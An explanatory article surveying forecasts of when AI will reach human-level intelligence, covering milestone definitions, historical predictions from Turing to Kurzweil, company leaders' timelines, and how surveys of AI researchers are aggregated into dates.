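# When AI will match or exceed human intelligence: the forecasts, and whether AI's limitations will be removed

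## What a forecast of human-level AI predicts

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that matches people across most intellectual work. People have been predicting when it will arrive since 1950, and current forecasts range from 2027 to the second half of the century. Some forecasts rest on one person's judgement. Others come from surveys of AI researchers, panels of experienced forecasters, estimates of the computing power a human-level system would need, or trends in what AI can already do. A few forecasters build models in which AI speeds up the research that improves it.

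Human-level AI is often called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, came up with the term in 2001, and Ben Goertzel used it as the title of a book. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Legg did not know that another writer, Gubrud, had used the term earlier. Researchers still disagree about what AGI means and how to measure it, so two people who both forecast "AGI" may be predicting different events.

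### How current AI works and how researchers test it

Today's leading models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths, called weights, can be adjusted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build these models in stages. In pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model gets something wrong. This gives it broad knowledge. Post-training then refines the model for use, often by reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward can come from people's ratings or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is right or the code works. Developers have also trained models to write out intermediate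 steps before they answer, which helps most with problems whose answers can be checked in this way. Developers turn a model into an agent by giving it tools, such as a web browser, a memory and control of a computer, and letting it pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, which lets researchers compare models with one another and with people. By the end of 2025, leading models scored over 90% on MMLU, a set of undergraduate-level exam questions, and over 80% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Such scores tend to overstate what models can do, because test questions sometimes leak into the training data and many benchmarks cover only narrow tasks. Bengio and colleagues therefore warn of an "evaluation gap" between test results and performance at work.

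The gap between AI's performance on benchmarks and at work can be very wide. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. Benchmark results implied lengths 33 times those OpenAI recorded in its own internal work, and 41 times Google's. These ratios are rough because the tasks differed, but a forecast based on test scores will start from a much higher estimate of AI's ability than one based on office work.

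As of December 2026, AI outperforms nearly everyone at some intellectual work but does worse than ordinary professionals at other work. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof runs to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and independent mathematicians verified it within a day, according to Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the newest public version of Claude put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into checkable form in 30 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that the abilities useful for AI research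 are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Models are still weaker at tasks that require judgement. METR had models design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### The milestones

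Four milestones recur in the forecasts: high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the full automation of labour, AGI and superintelligence. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the source of the first two, an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The definition of AGI is the one used by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group of specialists and skilled forecasters, and appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The wording below for superintelligence comes from the forecaster Eli Lifland in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026).

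| Milestone | What AI must be able to do | Physical work | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | Counts | Below that of human workers |
| Full automation of labour | "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that unaided machines could do each one better and more cheaply than people | Counts | Below that of human workers |
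| AGI (LEAP) | "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation", by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job | Does not count | At most five times that of human labour |
| Superintelligence | "much better than the best humans at every cognitive task" | Does not count | No condition |

The milestones' definitions matter more than their names. Both survey milestones exclude work for which being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, but include all other work, such as surgery and truck driving. A system that could not wire a house would therefore fail to meet them but could still meet LEAP's. LEAP also allows higher costs, since a machine would qualify even if it cost four times as much as the employee it outperformed. But LEAP defines the required skill more precisely. The machine has to beat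 a professional who is better than nine in ten of their colleagues, whereas the survey refers only to "human workers", which respondents could take to mean typical workers or excellent ones.

There are many other definitions. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as AI that does "most economically valuable work", but doesn't specify how much counts as "most". Some forecasters instead predict when "transformative AI" will arrive, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Because this definition is based on AI's effects, a system could meet it while still failing at many things people do easily. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the range and skill of a well-educated adult. It divides those abilities into ten domains, such as reasoning, memory and perception, and scores AI on adapted versions of psychologists'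 tests of human intelligence. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, its 2025 successor, scored 57%. GPT-5 did worst at storing long-term memories. These scores let people track progress, but a system at 57% is not necessarily a little over halfway to AGI in years, since the last domains AI masters may be the hardest.

Other forecasters give no definition. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ends its list of predictions for the coming year with only "AGI 2027". Benaich grades the list every autumn, and gave the previous year's ten predictions two hits, five partial hits and three misses. Lee (2026) pointed out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that nobody can grade "AGI 2027" in the same way, because it is unclear what would count as a hit.

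The 2023 survey shows that a forecast can depend heavily on the choice of milestone. Grace and colleagues combined the answers and found a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50% chance of the full automation of labour by 2116, 69 years later. This gap is strange because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Machines that can do every task should therefore be able to do every job, so full automation should arrive no later than HLMI. Slow adoption by employers cannot explain the gap, since both definitions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption".

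Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what explains the gap, which also exceeded sixty years in their 2016 and 2022 surveys. They note two differences in the questionnaire. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And before respondents estimated a date for full automation, they had to estimate dates for the automation of four particular jobs, then think of an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. It seems plausible that people who have just thought of a job that is especially hard to automate will give a later date than people thinking about "tasks" in the abstract. If so, at least one of the two answers, and perhaps both, depends heavily on the wording.

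### Ability, use and social change

Even when a forecast clearly defines human-level AI, its date could refer to different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes three: an ability first exists, probably inside the company that built the system; people use it widely; and it measurably changes productivity, jobs or the balance of power between states.

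Decades can pass between these events. Productivity across American manufacturing did not rise until twenty to forty years after factories first adopted electricity. Sarma and colleagues caution against expecting the old delays to repeat, because software spreads faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 need not disagree, since the first is usually predicting when AI will gain the ability and the second when that ability will have effects.

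All four milestones in the table are about what AI is able to do, though LEAP comes closer to measuring use by requiring that the system be commercially available. Ability and use are easy to confuse, as Sarma and colleagues do when they write that full automation of labour "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". The survey's instructions rule out that reading.

The events don't have to come in that order, either. LEAP's organisers separately asked about AI's effect on society, using a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by importance. On average, the panel's experts gave a 70% chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Yet their median date for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100, is 2050. These experts evidently think that AI well short of AGI could change much of society.

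### Median and modal years

When newspapers report a forecast as a single year, the forecast itself is nearly always a spread of probability over many years. Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, and spreads the remaining 43% thinly over the decades after that. The most likely single year, called the mode, is 2027, even though the forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that human-level AI won't arrive that year. The median is the point by which the forecaster thinks it is as likely as not to have arrived. The chances add up to 20% by the end of 2027, 35% by the end of 2028, 47% by the end of 2029 and 57% by the end of 2030, so the median falls in 2030, when the total passes 50%.

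The mode tends to come before the median in forecasts of this sort because the spread is lopsided. Human-level AI cannot arrive earlier than today, but an unforeseen obstacle could delay it for a very long time. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), for example, forecasts an "Automated Coder", an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to code. Assuming that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, Lifland gives a 10% chance of this by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. The 50% date is about two and a half years after the 10% date but about four decades before the 90% date. Reporting only "January 2030" leaves out both the real chance of a much earlier date and the long tail of late ones.

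The best-known confusion between the two kinds of year concerns *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). *AI 2027* is a scenario that describes, almost month by month, how AI companies automate their own research and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. Many readers took the title as a confident prediction. Lifland, one of the writers, explained in an interview with AXRP that the story's timing followed lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the project began in early 2024. That median had moved later by the time of publication in April 2025, but the team kept the date because changing it would have meant a great deal of rewriting and they still regarded 2027 as the most likely year or close to it. By then, Kokotajlo's median for AGI, which they define as AI that at least equals top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, was 2028, and Lifland's was 2031.

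When the group published new estimates some months later, several newspapers reported that the writers had postponed their doomsday. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objected that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared the old modal year with new figures of a different kind. The forecasts had moved later, but by less than the headlines implied. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035, a shift of roughly three and a half years. Counting from the 2027 in the title to Lifland's new median would give nearly eight years. The group accepted part of the blame because it had not displayed its old medians or its new modal year prominently, though in November 2025 it had added a note to the scenario's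 opening page explaining that 2027 was the mode.

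## Predictions by individual researchers and futurists, 1950 to 2026

The oldest way to forecast human-level AI is for one well-informed person to estimate the year it will arrive. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) made the first famous forecast of this kind. He proposed an "imitation game", in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes of questioning.

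Turing supported the date with a rough calculation. He thought the computer would need to store about a billion binary digits, or 125 megabytes, and he expected writing the program to be harder than providing the storage. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his pace for fifty years could finish it if none of their work had to be discarded. He acknowledged that the forecast was a conjecture, and defended publishing it on the grounds that conjectures can suggest useful research.

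No program met this standard in 2000. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported five-minute tests in which interrogators took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Turing's prediction came true about 25 years late. It did not require human-level AI, because holding a short conversation turned out to be easier than doing most jobs.

### Optimism in the 1950s and 1960s

In a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down early forecasts and found that optimism about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. Programs of the time could play games and solve some mathematical problems. Some researchers believed that a program able to play great chess would have captured the core of human thought, and many expected to learn how people think within a few years.

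The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon made the most quoted prediction, that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser dates it to 1960, which puts the deadline at 1980, though writers often date it to 1965. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. But comparative advantage determines which jobs are worth giving to machines, and people can have it even if machines are better at every job. Simon's prediction had not come true by 1980, and machines still cannot do all the work that people can. In 1957 he also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

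Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" few parts of human intellect would remain beyond machines. He based this on existing programs that could play games, learn to play them and handle some ordinary language. "A generation" is vague, but on any normal reading it had passed by 2000. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted Minsky making a much bolder prediction, that a machine with average human intelligence would exist in "three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it. Muehlhauser gives good reasons to distrust the article, which misspelled the name of the robot it was about and called Turing "Ronald". Minsky later recalled agreeing with a colleague, John McCarthy, that it would take between four and four hundred years. Muehlhauser could find no similar remark by McCarthy from before 1977, so what Minsky believed in 1970 remains uncertain.

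The British mathematician I. J. Good changed his forecast several times. In 1959 he guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives roughly 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he predicted 1978 and put the cost at about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. In 1965 he defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. He argued that such a machine could design better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one in the twentieth century. By 1970 his date was 1994, plus or minus ten years.

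In 1962, Good argued from evolution that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but our ancestors spent only about a million of them in human form. He thought a machine with a baby's intelligence would cost many times more than the lizard machine, and one with the intelligence of a baby Newton only slightly more than that. His argument assumes that the abilities that took longest to evolve will also take longest to engineer. AI has not developed in that order, since it can now prove hard theorems while robots still struggle with housework. Good was more accurate about the kind of machine required. In his 1965 article, excerpted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, he argued that it would probably have to be "ultraparallel", and today's models do run on chips that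 carry out thousands of operations at once.

These famous predictions probably make the early field look more optimistic than it was. Muehlhauser notes that the vast majority of early AI publications gave no date, and sceptics may have had less reason to write about the subject. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested in 1961 that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a new type of computer, in which no single component had a simple function. This nearly describes a modern neural network, but Shannon did not say when such a computer would arrive. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1965 that the methods then in use would not lead to human-level AI. Muehlhauser judges that Dreyfus was largely correct, for roughly the right reasons, though AI researchers mostly ignored him.

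### Dates based on computer hardware

After about 1973, few experts treated human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. Muehlhauser knew of only three published predictions by individuals between 1971 and 1992. All three extrapolated the trend in computing power to find when computers would match the brain's estimated power.

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain would take 100 trillion instructions a second. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) predicted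 that cheap machines would have this much power in the 2020s.

The weakest part of the estimate is the scaling from retina to brain. Moravec scaled by size, but he also put the number of nerve cells at 100 million in the retina and 100 billion in the brain. Scaling by nerve cells would multiply the retina's requirement by 1,000 and make the estimate for the brain a hundred times smaller. An earlier estimate, which he recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, was 10 trillion operations a second, available in a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030. If computing power per dollar doubles every eighteen months, even a hundredfold error changes the date by only about ten years.

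The hardware Moravec predicted arrived roughly on time. A graphics card that went on sale in 2022 for about $1,600 could do around 80 trillion arithmetic operations a second, which is roughly the power he attributed to the brain, but the card alone does not provide human-level AI. Moravec also expected "big computers at the factory" to learn from large sets of examples and the results to be copied into many smaller machines, much as companies now train and distribute AI models.

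Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993) based a bolder forecast on the same trend. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used "singularity" for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence takes over technological progress and the future becomes impossible to foresee. He expected such intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. It had not arrived by 2023, but 2030 has not yet passed. He thought it could also come by routes other than AI, including direct links between brains and computers. He warned that the software would probably be tricky to write, in which case self-aware machines would have to wait for hardware substantially more powerful than the brain. He thought the singularity might never happen if single nerve cells did far more computing than most people supposed.

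### Kurzweil's argument

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has made the fullest case for using trends in hardware to predict when AI will reach human level, mainly in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He predicts that by 2029 AI will pass a demanding version of the Turing test, his standard for human-level AI, and that the singularity will follow in 2045.

Kurzweil based his argument on the price of computing. He plotted the calculations per second that $1,000 could buy since about 1900 and found exponential growth through five technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits. He concluded that when one technology reaches its limits, another replaces it. He explained the growth by a general law that each generation of technology helps to create the next one faster. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, point out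 that this law puts biological evolution, technology and computing into a single category, and that the main evidence for it is Kurzweil's own expertise. The trend in computing prices is much better supported than the law.

Kurzweil then estimated the brain's computing power at 10 million billion calculations a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Like Moravec, he scaled up from the computing needed to imitate particular parts of the brain. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by the early 2020s. The 2022 graphics card fell short by a factor of about 200, or by less if one counts the low-precision arithmetic that AI models can use.

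The next step, from hardware to intelligence, is the weakest. A computer as powerful as a brain does nothing intelligent without the right software. Armstrong and Sotala argue that people can forecast progress fairly well when it comes from steady work and money, but not when it needs a new idea. They give the Riemann hypothesis as an example of the second kind, since nobody could sensibly predict when someone would prove it. A forecast of AI based on computing power works only if the forecaster can show that no new ideas are needed, and many such forecasts omit this argument.

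Kurzweil argued that brain scanners, like computers, were improving exponentially, and that by the late 2020s researchers would understand the brain well enough to copy its methods. But developers built today's leading models by training them on huge numbers of examples, without copying the brain's methods. Kurzweil was right that cheaper computing would lead to far more capable machines, but mostly wrong about how. His prediction that AI would reach human level by 2029 could still prove correct.

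Kurzweil's date for the singularity depends on the same trend continuing for much longer. He calculated that by the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy as much computing power as ten billion human brains. Spending a trillion dollars a year would then add a billion times the computing power of all human brains combined each year. Even if the calculation is right, it doesn't show how much intelligence that computing power would produce.

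Kurzweil's 2029 prediction is easy to check because in 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass the Turing test by then. The rules require two-hour interviews with each candidate, which are much harder to pass than the five-minute conversations Turing proposed. Kurzweil kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). Most experts thought 2029 was far too early when he first predicted it, but several heads of AI companies now expect human-level AI sooner.

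### What the predictions have in common

Armstrong and Sotala looked for patterns in 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year. He used the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, and the year by which the forecaster saw a 50% chance of human-level AI if one was given. If someone predicted only a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used that date without adjusting it.

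Experts' predictions commonly differed by fifty years, but many predictions put human-level AI about twenty years ahead. Of the 62 predictions that the study classed as expert, 21 put it between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 classed as non-expert. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. A date about twenty years off is convenient for forecasters because it makes their work seem important but is too distant to embarrass them soon. Armstrong and Sotala considered the cluster only weak evidence that experts prefer such dates. They also gave a simpler reason to expect poor forecasts. People become good at judgements when they quickly learn whether they were right, and forecasters of human-level AI have never had that feedback.

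The study also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. It compared 55 predictions with the forecasters' life expectancies, and only 12 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected date of death. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later version of the collection, supports this result. If the theory were true, older forecasters should predict shorter waits, but the correlation between age and predicted wait was almost exactly zero.

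The comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that the study's spreadsheet had no column for expertise. The study had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction rested on "expert authority" or on something else, such as a model or a philosophical argument. As a result, Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared as both an expert and a non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that the finding was an error.

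Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by occupation, and AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* reported the results. Among AGI researchers, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everyone else. The groups are small, but their predictions differ, so the original conclusion that experts and amateurs forecast alike does not hold, though this does not mean that the experts forecast well.

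In the cleaned collection of 65 predictions, the median date among those made since 2000 was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. According to AI Impacts, public statements also gave dates roughly ten years earlier than surveys of similar people, perhaps because people with surprising views are more eager to announce them. The cleaned sample is still narrow, since Muehlhauser found that about 70% of it came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and people interviewed by one blogger.

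### Company leaders, academics and sceptics

The table lists dated predictions by company leaders and prominent researchers. Amodei's come from his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, and Musk's from the World Economic Forum in Davos. Some of the older predictions may no longer reflect the speaker's views.

| Speaker | Date of statement | What AI would be able to do | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | January 2026 | Outdo Nobel laureates in most relevant fields and work alone for days or weeks | Possibly within one to two years, possibly much later |
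| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | October 2025 | Carry out AI research projects by itself | March 2028, as a company goal |
| Demis Hassabis, chairman of Google DeepMind | October 2026 | Everything the human mind can do cognitively | Two to three years |
| Elon Musk, founder of xAI | January 2026 | Be smarter than any one person | By the end of 2026 or in 2027 |
| Geoffrey Hinton, neural-network pioneer | May 2023 | Be more intelligent than people | 5 to 20 years, without much confidence |
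| Yoshua Bengio, neural-network pioneer | 2023 | Surpass human intelligence | 5 to 20 years |
| Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta | October 2024 | Reason, plan and understand the physical world as people do | Perhaps ten years |
| François Chollet, creator of the ARC-AGI reasoning tests | August 2025 | Learn new skills as efficiently as people | About five years |
| Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist | 2022 | Pass at least three of five varied tests | Not by 2029 |

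Hassabis has changed his forecast the most clearly. For a long time he said that AGI was at least five to ten years away, according to the technology journalist 程 (2026) in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) reports that he said three to five years in June 2026 and told the *Wall Street Journal* two to three in October. In those four months, the latest date in his range moved from about mid-2031 to late 2029, whereas in the old pattern of forecasts AI always stayed about twenty years away.

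Hassabis does not appear to have made AGI easier to reach by lowering the standard for it. He has proposed testing for AGI by giving a system only the scientific knowledge available in 1901 and seeing whether it could produce Einstein's discoveries of 1905. At a public talk at MIT on 3 December 2026, he again said that AGI might be only a few years off, but that two things were missing. According to 虎嗅网's *诺奖得主哈萨比斯最新访谈* (2026), he said that current systems still make mistakes on basic questions and cannot come up with an original conjecture on the level of the Riemann hypothesis. AI had helped to prove that hypothesis only weeks earlier, but proposing it is a different ability.

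It is hard to judge how far to trust company leaders' forecasts. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers-advice charity, notes that these leaders see the next generation of models before anyone else and have been among the most accurate about recent progress. They also need to attract investment, and they have tended to be too optimistic. Musk, for example, said in 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one person by the end of 2025. In Hassabis's case, inside knowledge and the need for investment are closely connected. 澎湃新闻 names progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he runs, as one basis for his new date, and that company raised $2.1 billion in May 2026.

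People who think AGI is close are more likely to work on it, so the heads of AI companies would probably be an optimistic group even if they had no financial interest in early dates. In the older predictions, AGI researchers gave earlier dates than other AI researchers long before there was much money in the field. This selection bias is a reason to adjust the company heads' dates later, but it does not explain why Hassabis's date moved so much closer in 2026, since he had been running an AI company all along.

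Some people with less to gain have also shortened their estimates. Hinton had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but gave the much shorter estimate in the table around the time he left Google in 2023. Chollet, long a critic of the idea that larger language models would lead to AGI, cut his estimate from ten years to five. But sceptics can also have something to gain. LeCun, who thinks language models cannot learn enough about the physical world from text, has since founded a company to develop an alternative.

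Marcus's prediction is the easiest of the nine to check. In 2022 he offered to bet Musk $100,000 that by 2029 AI would be able to do fewer than three of five things: explain what is happening in a film, answer questions about a novel, work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form a computer can check. Musk did not take the bet. Claude's conversion of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem suggests that AI has now done the last of these or is close to it. AI still seems far from working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen.

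## Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys collect forecasts from hundreds or thousands of people instead of relying on one person's judgement. The organisers choose whom to ask and give everyone the same definition, so the result depends less on who chooses to announce a date. The largest series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. She explains its methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

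The best-known result of the series is the 2023 survey's estimate of a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. The organisers calculated that year from answers that varied enormously, and a different wording of the question would have produced a very different year.

### From answers to a date

For the 2023 survey, the organisers listed everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading AI research venues. They found email addresses for 20,066 of these researchers, of which 18,459 worked, and offered $50 for taking part. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. To keep the survey short, the organisers put most questions to a random selection of respondents. They received 1,714 answers about HLMI and, from a separate group, 774 about the full automation of labour.

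The questions about dates came in two forms. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of existing. The other half estimated the chance that HLMI would exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. Either way, each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability.

Combining the two forms requires a probability from each person for every year. The organisers therefore fitted a smooth curve, rising from 0% towards 100%, to each person's three points. They used the gamma distribution, a standard family of lopsided curves. Two numbers determine a gamma curve, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually not three.

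Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, checked how much the choice of curve affects the combined forecast. More than 15% of the original curves fitted extremely badly. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. When Adamczewski instead used more flexible curves that pass through all three points each respondent gave, the combined forecast hardly changed, probably because most of the original curves fitted well enough.

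The last step is to average the curves, and the result can depend heavily on the rule used. Suppose there are two respondents, Ana and Ben. Ana is sure that HLMI will arrive between 2030 and 2050 and thinks every moment in that period is equally likely, so her 50% year is 2040. Ben thinks the same about the period from 2040 to 2140, so his 50% year is 2090. One rule is to average the two 50% years, which gives 2065.

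The other way is to average their probabilities for each year and see when the average reaches 50%:

| Start of year | Ana | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| 2048 | 90% | 8% | 49% |
| 2049 | 95% | 9% | 52% |

The average probability passes 50% during 2048, 17 years earlier than the date from averaging the 50% years. By then Ana is nearly certain, so her probability accounts for almost all of the 50%, and how long Ben expects to wait makes little difference. If Ben's period ran to 3040, averaging the 50% years would give 2290, but averaging the probabilities would still give late 2049.

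The Expert Survey averages probabilities. Averaging years would give a meaningless result, because a few respondents entered extremely large numbers. When respondents were asked how many years it would take for full automation to have a 50% chance, the mean answer was about 784,000 years and the median was 70.

Averaging probabilities has a weakness too, because it takes almost no account of how sceptical the sceptics are. If two people give chances of 1% and 10%, the average is 5.5%. If the more sceptical one says 0.1% instead, the average only falls to 5.05%, even though that person's estimate is ten times lower. Some forecasters prefer to convert probabilities to odds and take the geometric mean, which for two people means multiplying the odds and taking the square root. This gives 3.2% in the first case and 1.0% in the second. Adamczewski could not use that method because many respondents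 gave chances of exactly 0% or 100%, and a single 0% can reduce the combined forecast to zero.

He instead took the median of the respondents' probabilities for each year. This barely moves the 50% year for HLMI, but it narrows the combined forecast, putting less probability on very early and very late dates. He had little confidence that the median was better than the mean.

### The dates since 2012

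The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran an influential early survey in 2012 and 2013, published as *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They invited 549 people from four groups and received 170 replies. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading conferences and reported the results in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). The table compares the results of these surveys with those of the Expert Survey. It gives the total respondents for each survey, though fewer people answered each question.

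| Survey | Respondents | What AI must be able to do | Year by which the chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | Most human professions, at least as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 | HLMI; full automation of labour | 2061; 2136 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524 | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the typical person paid to do them | 2060 |
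| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | 738 | HLMI; full automation of labour | 2060; 2164 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 | HLMI; full automation of labour | 2047; 2116 |

The surveys in the first two rows used different methods, so the gap between them doesn't show that researchers became twenty years more pessimistic between 2013 and 2016. Müller and Bostrom set a much easier standard, since a machine could meet it without being able to do every task or costing less than a person. They also reported the median of the years people gave instead of averaging probability curves. The mean of those years was 2081, four decades later than the median.

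Some accounts give 2058 for the 2016 survey, but the organisers use 2061, which matches the 45-year wait they reported. Small discrepancies like this can arise when someone processes the answers again. For example, AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* first gave the 2022 result as 2059, and the organisers later gave it as 2060.

The most recent survey in the series dates from December 2024. AI Impacts published its report on the survey in September 2026, under a title that sums up the respondents' views, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. At least one of their estimates was still far too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that the median estimate for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems,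 was about 2054. A mathematician working with Claude proved one of those seven, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

Respondents who are asked how likely HLMI is to exist by a given year predict much later dates than those who are asked by what year it will have a given chance of existing. In the 2023 survey, the combined answers to the first question gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2057, while answers to the second gave a 50% chance by 2040. The published date of 2047 comes from combining the two.

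This difference appears in the raw answers, so curve fitting does not cause it. When the organisers asked how many years it would take for HLMI to become 50% likely, the median answer was 20. When they asked other respondents how likely HLMI was within 20 years, the median answer was 30%. They had assigned respondents to the two questions at random, so the groups presumably held much the same beliefs. Grace and colleagues found the same pattern in 2016 and 2022.

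Respondents with a settled view of when HLMI will arrive would describe the same curve whichever form of the question they received. Many probably have no such view and work out an answer on the spot, so they may take the numbers in the question as hints about what answer is reasonable. Neither form is clearly better, and averaging the results gives a compromise between two answers that cannot both be right.

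### Why tasks and jobs give different dates

Asking about jobs instead of tasks makes an even bigger difference. In the 2023 survey, the date for full automation is 69 years later than the date for HLMI. The gap also appears in the raw answers. Among people asked how many years it would take to reach fixed probabilities, the median for a 50% chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for full automation. Among those asked how likely each was within fixed numbers of years, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for full automation.

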